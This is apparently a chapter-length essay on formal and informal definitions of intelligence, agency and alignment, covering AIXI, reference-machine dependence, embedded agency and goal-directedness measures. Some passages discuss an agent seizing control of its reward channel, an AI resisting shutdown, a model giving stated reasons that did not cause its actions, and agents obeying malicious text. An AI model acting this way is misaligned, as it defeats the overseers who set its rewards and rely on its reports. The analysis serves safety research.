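### From a sentence to an equation

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards take the place of goals because some machines, like dogs, can't understand a task explained in words. An environment can instead reward the agent for winning at chess or solving a puzzle, and the agent has to work out the task from the rewards.

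The agent, written π, is a policy. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. This total could be infinite over an infinite future. Discounting would prevent that, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 hardly looks more than 20 steps ahead, and somebody would have to choose the factor. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

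Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every such environment whose probabilities a program can compute. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight. They give simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. IQ tests treat 10 as the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to favour the same kind of reasoning.

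They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. Every additional bit halves an environment's weight, so the agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

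where the sum runs over all the environments.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a tiny weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. An agent that plans two steps ahead scores higher still, because it will climb a playground slide for the ride down, while an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

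AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its choice at step k of a life of m steps as

a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that would respond to the agent's actions with a particular series of observations and rewards. ℓ(q) is the program's length, and shorter programs get more weight. The square brackets contain the rewards still to come. At each remaining step, the alternating maxima and sums take the best action and add up the possible responses by weight. "Arg max" picks the action with the highest resulting total.

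Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every string. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a defect in a definition, because they think it is better to define the ideal and then approximate it. For example, if mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Veness later worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

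Some critics objected that a huge table of precomputed answers could score well without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter replied that they care only about how well a machine performs, not how it does so. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, and their reply does the same, though openly, for anyone who wants to know whether the machine understands anything.

### The choice of reference machine

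The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the definition of K, that language is set by a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a constant, but *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that this constant is as large as a program that translates between the two machines. Many machines can fill this role, including a large language model if it picks its output deterministically.

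An invented example shows why the constant matters. Suppose there are only two environments, with K values of 3 and 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while agent B scores 0.2 and 1.

| | K values of 3 and 5 | K values of 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Agent B | 0.056 | 0.131 |

With the first set of values, A is more than twice as intelligent as B. Another reference machine could swap the K values, which would make B more than four times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

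The choice of machine matters much less in pure prediction. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that some program generates, the number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's K. Changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes before the data outweigh that choice. But data never correct the weights in Υ, where lowering an environment's K by two bits multiplies its weight by four.

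Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be when nothing restricts the choice. (They used explicit discounting and a somewhat larger class of environments.)

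Their main construction starts with any policy that a program can carry out, such as "do nothing". They imagine an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward drops to zero forever, which they call going to hell. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight.

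Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an AIXI using this machine is 99% sure that moving leads to hell, and that doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.3 out of 1. Moving has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, so the agent stays still. It then never sees evidence against hell, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until it moves. It will therefore stay still as long as it expects a reasonably good reward from doing nothing.

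This takes surprisingly little bias. Leike and Hutter calculated that in this case, programs for the ordinary machine need only about seven more bits to run on the dogmatic one.

It follows that an AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure built with another, and that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version of the measure. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", although Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among its virtues in 2007.

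In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has this property, so one of AIXI's best-known merits does not set it apart. Any rival policy must at some point choose a different action from the original policy, and some computable environment gives the original full reward from then on and the rival nothing. The toy definition of agency had the same problem with the all-zero scoring rule.

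The physicist Markus Müller tried to save the measure by finding a natural reference machine. He considered how easily universal machines simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal requires that programs translate to and from some standard machine with little overhead, but someone still has to choose the standard.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. One such agent, BayesExp, eventually performs nearly optimally on average, whichever machine is used. But it must try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because poor performance is then the best still possible.

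Another objection to the weights applies whichever machine is chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number-sequence example is indeed weak support for that appeal, since it mostly shows what the writers of IQ tests reward. If the appeal fails, finding a natural machine would not be enough to justify the weights.

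### An agent outside its world

All these results assume that the agent and its environment are separate, but a real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world the system is trying to affect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) raised this problem informally in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from MIRI. Legg and Hutter's sum includes every suitable computable environment, but only some possible worlds contain the agent, and nobody had said which ones or how to weight them.

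Soares and Fallenstein raised another objection that concerns alignment more directly. The measure scores agents by the rewards they observe, so a high-scoring agent would probably seize control of its observation channel rather than do what the rewards were meant to encourage. Legg and Hutter had noticed that an agent with full control over its rewards could give itself the maximum, much like a person taking drugs. They avoided this by defining the reward as part of the environment, but that definition doesn't stop an agent from taking control of the reward if it can reach the part of the world that generates it.

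Scoring what happens in the world instead is difficult, even when the goal is concrete. The goal of making diamond can be described in terms of carbon atoms, but it still requires some way to find the carbon atoms in whatever model of the world the agent has learned.

Demski and Garrabrant, also of MIRI, gave the objection about separation its best-known form. They describe Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change. AIXI is like Alexei. It considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so no environment it considers can contain it. An embedded agent like Emmy differs from Alexei in several connected ways:

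- She has no clearly defined channels for input and output.
- She is smaller than her environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it.
- She can think about herself and change herself.
- She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else.

Even choosing becomes puzzling for Emmy, since her decision is just another fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. The trouble comes from the statement S, "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

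1. Suppose S has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. S is then true. Taking the $5 really does bring $5, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, as "I take the $10" now is.
3. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, if a logical system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, the system can prove the statement. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

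The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities, because an agent that is certain it won't take the $10 has to divide zero by zero to work out what would happen if it did. Demski and Garrabrant describe their work as an informal survey, but this failure would be hard to discover without the logic.

### Putting the agent inside

Formal attempts to embed the agent began before *Embedded Agency*. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled an agent as simply a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can say much about intelligence.

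In 2015, MIRI researchers tried to use a reflective oracle to give AIXI hypotheses that could include AIXI itself. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. This could create a paradox, because a program could use the oracle to check whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering such a question at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, an AIXI-like agent can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. A later paper showed that a program can approximate one of these oracles more and more closely, though without any limit on its running time.

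Wyeth and Hutter returned to the more obvious idea of letting AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They point out that people usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail, and they found a partial proof. Their example is a very simple environment in which the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule, however many times it has held.

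But an adversary has to choose the actions, and the agent might never produce such a sequence. The predictor's probabilities can also add up to less than 1, and rescaling them fixes the problem for every computable environment without randomness. Nobody yet knows whether the agent would behave well in reasonable environments, though it is commonly assumed to fail.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) describes agents that have beliefs about whole universes, each including the agent and its surroundings. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, a condition known as having a grain of truth. The paper uses reflective oracles to meet this condition while still letting agents consider every computable universe.

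These agents can behave differently from AIXI towards copies of themselves. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of its twin's choice, and so cooperates. The preference for simplicity makes this reasoning more likely, because two similar agents take less code to describe than two unrelated ones. Causal decision theorists would defect, because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

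*From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits this work with addressing AIXI's inability to consider itself part of its environment or to consider other agents like itself. That seems fair, but the work deals with only some of Emmy's difficulties. An agent that uses an oracle to weigh every computable universe is not smaller than its world in the way Emmy is. The theory also still favours universes that are simple relative to a reference machine, so Leike and Hutter's problem probably still applies.

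### Which flaws took a proof

Informal argument was enough to expose two of the largest flaws: AIXI is not part of the world it acts in, and observed reward is a poor substitute for what people want. Proofs about AIXI were unlikely to reveal the first flaw because they assumed that the agent is separate from its environment.

Careful readers of the definition of K could see that the measure depended on the reference machine, and Legg and Hutter said so, but it took a proof to show that this dependence could turn the best agent into nearly the worst. A proof also showed that Pareto optimality was an empty criterion, thirteen years after Hutter had counted it in AIXI's favour.

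This history gives some support to modelling early. Legg and Hutter's survey of expert definitions didn't lead them to question the boundary between agent and environment, which the phrase "achieve goals in a wide range of environments" already assumes. The assumption was easier to see once there was an exact formula to criticise. The formula also gave critics a claim of their own to prove, which they have not yet done for an AIXI that predicts its own actions.

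## Clarifying "agent" and "aligned" in words

Legg and Hutter's formula gives agents a score, but it doesn't help decide what counts as an agent. Deciding that takes four informal steps: separating the different meanings of the word, listing clear examples and clear non-examples, stating what the definition is for, and writing down the conditions any acceptable definition must meet.

### Four steps towards a definition

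Some senses of "agent" have little to do with one another. A lawyer is a client's agent because she acts on the client's behalf. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, the agent is whatever does the learning. Philosophers mostly use the word for something that acts rather than only being acted on. Someone who asks whether a chatbot is an agent could mean whether its promises bind the company that runs it, or whether it acts in the philosophers' sense, and the two questions may have different answers.

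A list of cases then shows what the chosen sense includes. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a bacterium swimming towards food as a clear case of an agent. Its non-cases include a kitten being warmed by its mother and a person with Parkinson's disease whose hands shake. These non-cases are useful because each lacks only one requirement for agency. The kitten benefits from the warmth but does nothing to get it, while the person produces the tremor but not for any purpose.

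The purpose of a definition determines which differences matter. The AI safety post *Agency from a causal perspective* uses "agency" to mean goal-directedness, because an AI system with the wrong goals could become a capable adversary. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) aims to help regulators match oversight to risk, so it distinguishes a financial AI system that can only recommend trades from one that can also carry them out, which a biologist studying bacteria wouldn't need to do.

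The last step is to write the adequacy conditions. Dung proposes six in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. A definition should not depend on how a system came to exist or on what it is made of. Agency should explain something that intelligence or consciousness doesn't already explain. The definition should also stay close to established use, clearly classify most things as agents or non-agents, and describe how agents differ from one another.

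These conditions assume that a machine could be an agent. Dung justifies this by saying that a definition that excluded all machines could not describe the differences between them. That is a good reason for someone who wants to compare machines, but it doesn't refute a person who thinks that only living things act. Dung also presents his account before the conditions, whereas Tarski stated his condition first. Tarski's order is safer because it is easy to write conditions that a finished definition already meets.

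### What each account requires

The classical account starts from human action. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. A man working a pump can answer that he is filling the tank upstairs. If his knee jerks when a doctor taps it, he can only give a cause. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes too. In his view, the man pumps because he wants the tank to be full and believes that pumping will fill it, and this desire and belief together cause his movements.

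Davidson later raised a difficulty for this view himself. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. So for an action to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what that way is.

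Davidson also held that only creatures with a language have beliefs, which excludes dogs and babies as well as bacteria. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance counts far more systems as agents. Taking this stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work out its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but can expect it to protect its queen by assuming it knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett held that having beliefs and goals is just being reliably predictable in this way. The stance doesn't make everything an agent, however. Dung, who builds on Dennett's idea, points out that crediting a pocket calculator with the goal of calculating correctly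 doesn't help anyone predict or explain what it does. Formal versions of the stance are attempts to measure how much crediting a system with a goal has to help.

Barandiaran and colleagues looked for the minimum that any agent must have, and settled on three conditions.

- Individuality: the system must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building and repairing its own membrane. A gas fails because its container sets its limits.
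- Asymmetry: the system must adjust its exchanges with the environment in a way that the environment does not. It needn't supply most of the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements.
- Norms: the system's activity must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of physics, but a bacterium that swims away from food is failing at something it needs to do to survive.

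Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a kind of system that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, and it regulates its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep the network going. Such a system need not be alive, since a set of self-sustaining habits might qualify. But they exclude systems that merely optimise a function somebody else has fixed, which rules out most of what AI researchers call agents.

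Their account includes three equations. Two describe how the system and the environment change each other, and the third describes how the system alone changes the terms of that exchange. They admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as one of these terms and what to treat as an ordinary variable. That weakens their claim to have found a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer.

Other accounts were made with AI in mind. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin defends the practice of calling reinforcement learners agents but not supervised learners. In supervised learning, the training process compares each output with a correct answer. Reinforcement learning can instead favour an output because of what it leads to, such as a queen sacrifice that wins a chess game ten moves later. Butlin argues that this sensitivity to instrumental value gives rise to goals.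 In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Dung thinks acting for reasons takes more than this, and suggests a system may also have to reflect on its reasons and be able to reject them.

Dung replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with several graded ones, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Dung's five dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world without help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). In Dung's account, a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5.

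### Five test cases

The table applies most of these accounts to five cases. Barandiaran and colleagues classify the bacterium themselves, and Dennett and Dung both discuss chess computers. Most of the other entries come from applying each account's stated conditions, and the philosophers might dispute some of these classifications.

| | Intentional action | Intentional stance | Minimal agency | Butlin: learned instrumental value | Dung: dimensions |
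|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Barely | No | No | At most a trace of goal-directedness |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | No | Yes | Yes | No | Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy |
| Chess engine that learned by reinforcement | No | Yes | No | Yes | Goal-directed, plans well, little efficacy |
| Company | Disputed | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | High on most, intentionality disputed |
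| Language model with tools | Disputed | Yes | No | Depends on its training | Goal-directed, some efficacy, intentionality disputed |

The thermostat is a weak example of an agent by every criterion. It reacts to the room's temperature, but someone else chose the target, and it hasn't learned anything. A person who knows how the switch works can predict what the thermostat does without mentioning goals.

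Barandiaran and colleagues' account counts the bacterium as an agent but not the chess engine, and Butlin's does the reverse. The two accounts differ over what makes a goal a system's own. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the system's survival must depend on the goal. Swimming towards sugar keeps the bacterium alive, but winning matters only to the people who built and use the engine. For Butlin, the system must have learned how to reach the goal. The engine learned which moves lead to a win, whereas the bacterium inherited its response. If programmers had written the engine's strategy by hand, the engine would also fail Butlin's test, even if it played exactly the same moves. Dennett's verdict would stay the same, because his account depends only on whether the goal predicts the moves.

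A company is hard to classify because its parts are people. Its minutes may record a reason for closing a factory, but the belief and desire behind that reason may belong to its directors rather than to the company. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* compares the intention-based and self-maintenance accounts of agency, and argues that only the latter can show that groups are autonomous agents. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that social habits could form a self-sustaining network, but they leave collective agency for later work.

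A language model that has deleted a file can answer the question "Why?", so it seems to pass Anscombe's test. Davidson's account also requires the stated reason to have caused the deletion, but a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with it. Researchers could investigate whether the reason caused the deletion by looking inside the model, so part of the disagreement is about facts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the issue because their definition doesn't require an agent to have mental states like a person's.

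They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, the following scores when it has access to tools.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung compares such profiles by counting one system as having more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule and these scores, Claude has more agency than AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The rule doesn't rank Claude against the car, which has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. Anyone who wants a single ranking must decide how much each dimension matters, and that depends on what the ranking is for.

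### What an aligned system is aligned with

"Aligned" also needs clarifying, because a system has to be aligned with something. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel distinguished six things that could be. They can require different actions. In an invented example, Ana tells an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, because she is going to a wedding there that evening.

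- Instructions: the cheapest flight lands at midnight, and the assistant books it.
- Intentions: Ana obviously means the cheapest flight that gets her there in time, so the assistant books one that lands at noon, with a change in Madrid.
- Revealed preferences: on every past trip, Ana has asked for the cheapest flight and then paid extra for a direct one. The assistant books a direct flight.
- Ideal preferences, which are what she would want if she were informed and rational: airport staff plan to strike on Friday. If Ana knew this, she would want to fly on Thursday.
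- Interests: Ana has just had an operation, and flying could give her a blood clot. It would be better for her to stay at home, even if she understood the risk and still wanted to go.
- Values, meaning what the assistant morally ought to do by the standards of a person or a society: Ana promised to travel with her elderly father, who is afraid of flying alone. She would rather go by herself, but the assistant books two seats on his flight.

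All six assistants could be called aligned. Gabriel argues for looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than trying to discover the true moral theory and build it in.

In the same debate, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "alignment" more narrowly. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), he called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, a definition now known as intent alignment. It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that books a flight for Friday because it hasn't heard about a strike that day is mistaken but still aligned. The definition separates an AI that works against its user from one that is merely bad at its job, and those problems probably need different solutions.

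Christiano's definition doesn't say what counts as wanting, so most of Gabriel's distinctions come up again. It also assumes that the AI can try to do things. If Barandiaran and colleagues are right that a system has no goals of its own when someone else has set its objective, then a typical AI system isn't trying to do anything and can be neither aligned nor misaligned in this sense. Anyone who applies the definition to today's systems needs a more permissive account of goals, such as Dennett's.

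We can't use a theorem to choose among these targets, because a proof only shows what follows from its assumptions. If the assumptions describe only Ana, the assistant and the airlines, it doesn't follow that the assistant should do anything in particular. If they include a principle such as "satisfy people's ideal preferences", whoever wrote them has already chosen a target.

We can still learn a lot about each target from models. If an instruction mentions only price, even a simple model shows that an assistant following it will accept any number of extra hours to save one cent. For intentions, a model can show when the assistant should check what Ana meant. If a question causes her 1 unit of annoyance and the wrong ticket causes her 50, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 2%.

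Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that observing a person's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish what the person wants from the mistakes they make, even if we favour simpler explanations. Ana's past bookings fit the theory that she likes direct flights and chooses well, but they fit equally well with the theory that she hates direct flights and always makes the worst choice available. Working out her ideal preferences means correcting her mistakes, so the assistant needs some assumption about which choices were mistakes.

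A model can estimate the risk of a blood clot, but not whether going to the wedding is worth that risk. When values come from several people, a model can show that they don't determine a single answer. Suppose three relatives rank the ways of getting to the wedding as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fly | Drive | Train |
| Her brother | Drive | Train | Fly |
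| Her father | Train | Fly | Drive |

Two of the three people prefer flying to driving, two prefer driving to the train, and two prefer the train to flying. Whatever the assistant books, a majority would prefer something else. This is a reason to revise the target "do what most people want", but the mathematics doesn't determine how to revise it.

### When the meaning changes during an argument

Informal arguments can go wrong without anyone noticing if a word changes its meaning halfway through. For example:

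1. A chess engine is an agent.
2. Agents act to keep themselves in existence.
3. So a chess engine acts to keep itself in existence.

The first line is true if an agent is anything whose behavior we can predict well by taking the intentional stance. The second is true if agents are self-maintaining systems of the kind that Barandiaran and colleagues describe. No single meaning makes both lines true. There are serious arguments that a goal-directed AI might resist being switched off, but they depend on premises about its goals and options, and calling the AI an "agent" doesn't establish those premises.

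"Aligned" can change meaning in the same way. A developer might show that a model follows instructions, call it aligned, and then say that aligned models benefit humanity. But a model that follows a criminal's instructions may harm people. In both examples, replacing the word with its definition each time it appears shows whether the argument still works.

Another mistake is to treat a dispute about words as a dispute about facts. Dung holds that a language model that only produces text lacks even minimal efficacy, while an AI that plays a video game has a little, because it acts on a virtual world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank similar systems in the opposite order, giving ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy score of 2 and AlphaGo a score of 1. Both sides would agree that people read the chatbot's text and sometimes act on it, and that AlphaGo only changes a simulated board. They use the word "efficacy"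 differently, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count effects that pass through people and Dung doesn't.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers recommends testing such cases by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without the word "efficacy", the two sides here would have little left to disagree about except the practical question of which effects a regulator should worry about.

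Some disputes about definitions are partly disputes about facts. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that agency has an essential property, the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. If this ability explains most of what clear cases of agency have in common, then definitions that leave it out are missing something real. The claim that it does could turn out to be false. A similar claim about jade would be false, because jade is two different minerals.

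### The dispute over "AI agent"

In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) argues that something like this has happened. Two papers at the same AI conference had agents in their titles, but one described a group of language models that make medical decisions together, and the other described systems that learn games such as hide and seek through reinforcement learning. A benchmark made for one kind of agent may be meaningless for the other.

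Companies also define the word differently. Anthropic defines an agent as a system in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application. A program in which a model only chooses between "refund" and "no refund" would arguably meet LangChain's definition but not Anthropic's. One of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare requires an AI agent to run on a language model, so it excludes AlphaGo.

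Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals in several steps while adapting to circumstances, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. A robot vacuum cleaner meets these requirements, but a simple chatbot does not. Systems that meet them can have more or less "agenticness", a word Bent chose to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency".

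Bent excludes expert systems, which follow rules written in advance, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner meets all three even though Bent says it can't improve with experience. An expert system might still fail for another reason, such as having no effect on its environment. A list of clear cases and non-cases makes this kind of inconsistency easier to catch.

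Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes redefining "agent" as a basic unit of computing that pursues a goal, alongside the processes that operating systems use to execute programs. An agent in this sense works out what to do at runtime, using tools and surroundings that nobody modelled for it in advance, so a robot vacuum cleaner probably doesn't qualify. A program that keeps a group of servers in a chosen state may run for years without help, but it isn't an agent in this sense either, because it applies corrections that a developer specified beforehand.

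Foster calls this the difference between executing a policy and generating one. But in the formal sense of "policy", a language model with fixed parameters executes one just as the server program does. Foster acknowledges that such a model is a fixed function, and restates the distinction in terms of what designers have to supply. That version works better, but it means that whether a system is an agent depends partly on how much its designers specified.

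Some writers prefer to keep more than one meaning. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and treats "agentic AI" as a technical term that needn't imply agency in the philosophical sense. It quotes a passage that makes a similar distinction within "autonomy", according to which a system can be technically autonomous while only giving advice. This is the easiest solution, since nobody has to give up a word. But it works only if writers say which meaning they intend, and Bent's examples suggest that many don't.

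If we applied Chalmers's test and stopped using the word "agent", Anthropic and LangChain would have little left to disagree about. Foster would still claim that several common failures of deployed systems, such as runaway use of resources and obedience to malicious text, all happen because these systems decide what to do at runtime. That claim would matter just as much without the word, and engineers can check it.

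## Defining an agent by how well a goal predicts its behaviour

Under Dennett's intentional stance, we attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. This is one of the easier ideas about agency to formalise, because statisticians already know how to score predictions. Some people object that software can't have goals. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) thinks this objection deserves an answer, and that a mathematical answer would need definitions precise enough to measure whether a system has goals.

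### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two kinds of description of a system. A device description gives the system's response to each input. An agent description specifies a goal, on the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. They gave the two kinds equal prior probability, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each was given the observed behaviour.

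This method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and the square in front of it, while in the agent description, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more than 900 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, with the agent description nearly 100,000 times as probable.

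These odds depend on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for another. The odds favour the device description by about a trillion to one if an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, but they favour the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one if agents can change their goals. The method also considers only these two descriptions, so it gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device, though neither description predicted its movement well.

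Considering every possible device does not help either, because a program that works out what an agent would do is itself a device. Every agent therefore has a device description that is at most a fixed amount longer than its agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs to weaken this effect. They accept that whether a system counts as an agent is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

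### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how much a goal improves predictions of behaviour, instead of comparing two descriptions. In its main example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is equally likely to be in the left or the right one. The mouse can tell which square has the cheese. Calculating the score takes four steps.

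1. Choose a candidate utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, so this is the "maximum entropy" policy. It assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does.
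3. Find the policy in this set that best predicts the real mouse, by comparing the average logarithm of the probability that each policy gives to what the mouse does.
4. Subtract the result for a uniform guess, which gives every action the same probability.

For a single decision, the policies in the second step have the form

P(a | s) = exp(β U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β U(a′, s)),

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β measures how reliably the policy pursues the goal. If β is 0, the policy picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more often. With n available actions, the goal-directedness score is

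max over β of the average of [log P(a | s) − log(1/n)].

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. In base 2, the logarithm of 0.9 is −0.152 and the logarithm of 0.1 is −3.322, so the average is 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) = −0.469. A uniform guess averages −1, so the mouse scores 0.53 bits. Predicting the cheese with 99% confidence would have scored only 0.32 bits, because the logarithm heavily penalises that prediction the 10% of the time it is wrong.

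| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | Score in bits | Score with natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 1 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Never | −∞ | 1 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the numbers in their paper match the last column. Their own example is the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time.

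The score measures evidence. For example, if the mouse makes twenty choices and eighteen of them lead to the cheese, that sequence is about 1,570 times as probable for a mouse that chooses the cheese 90% of the time as for one that chooses at random.

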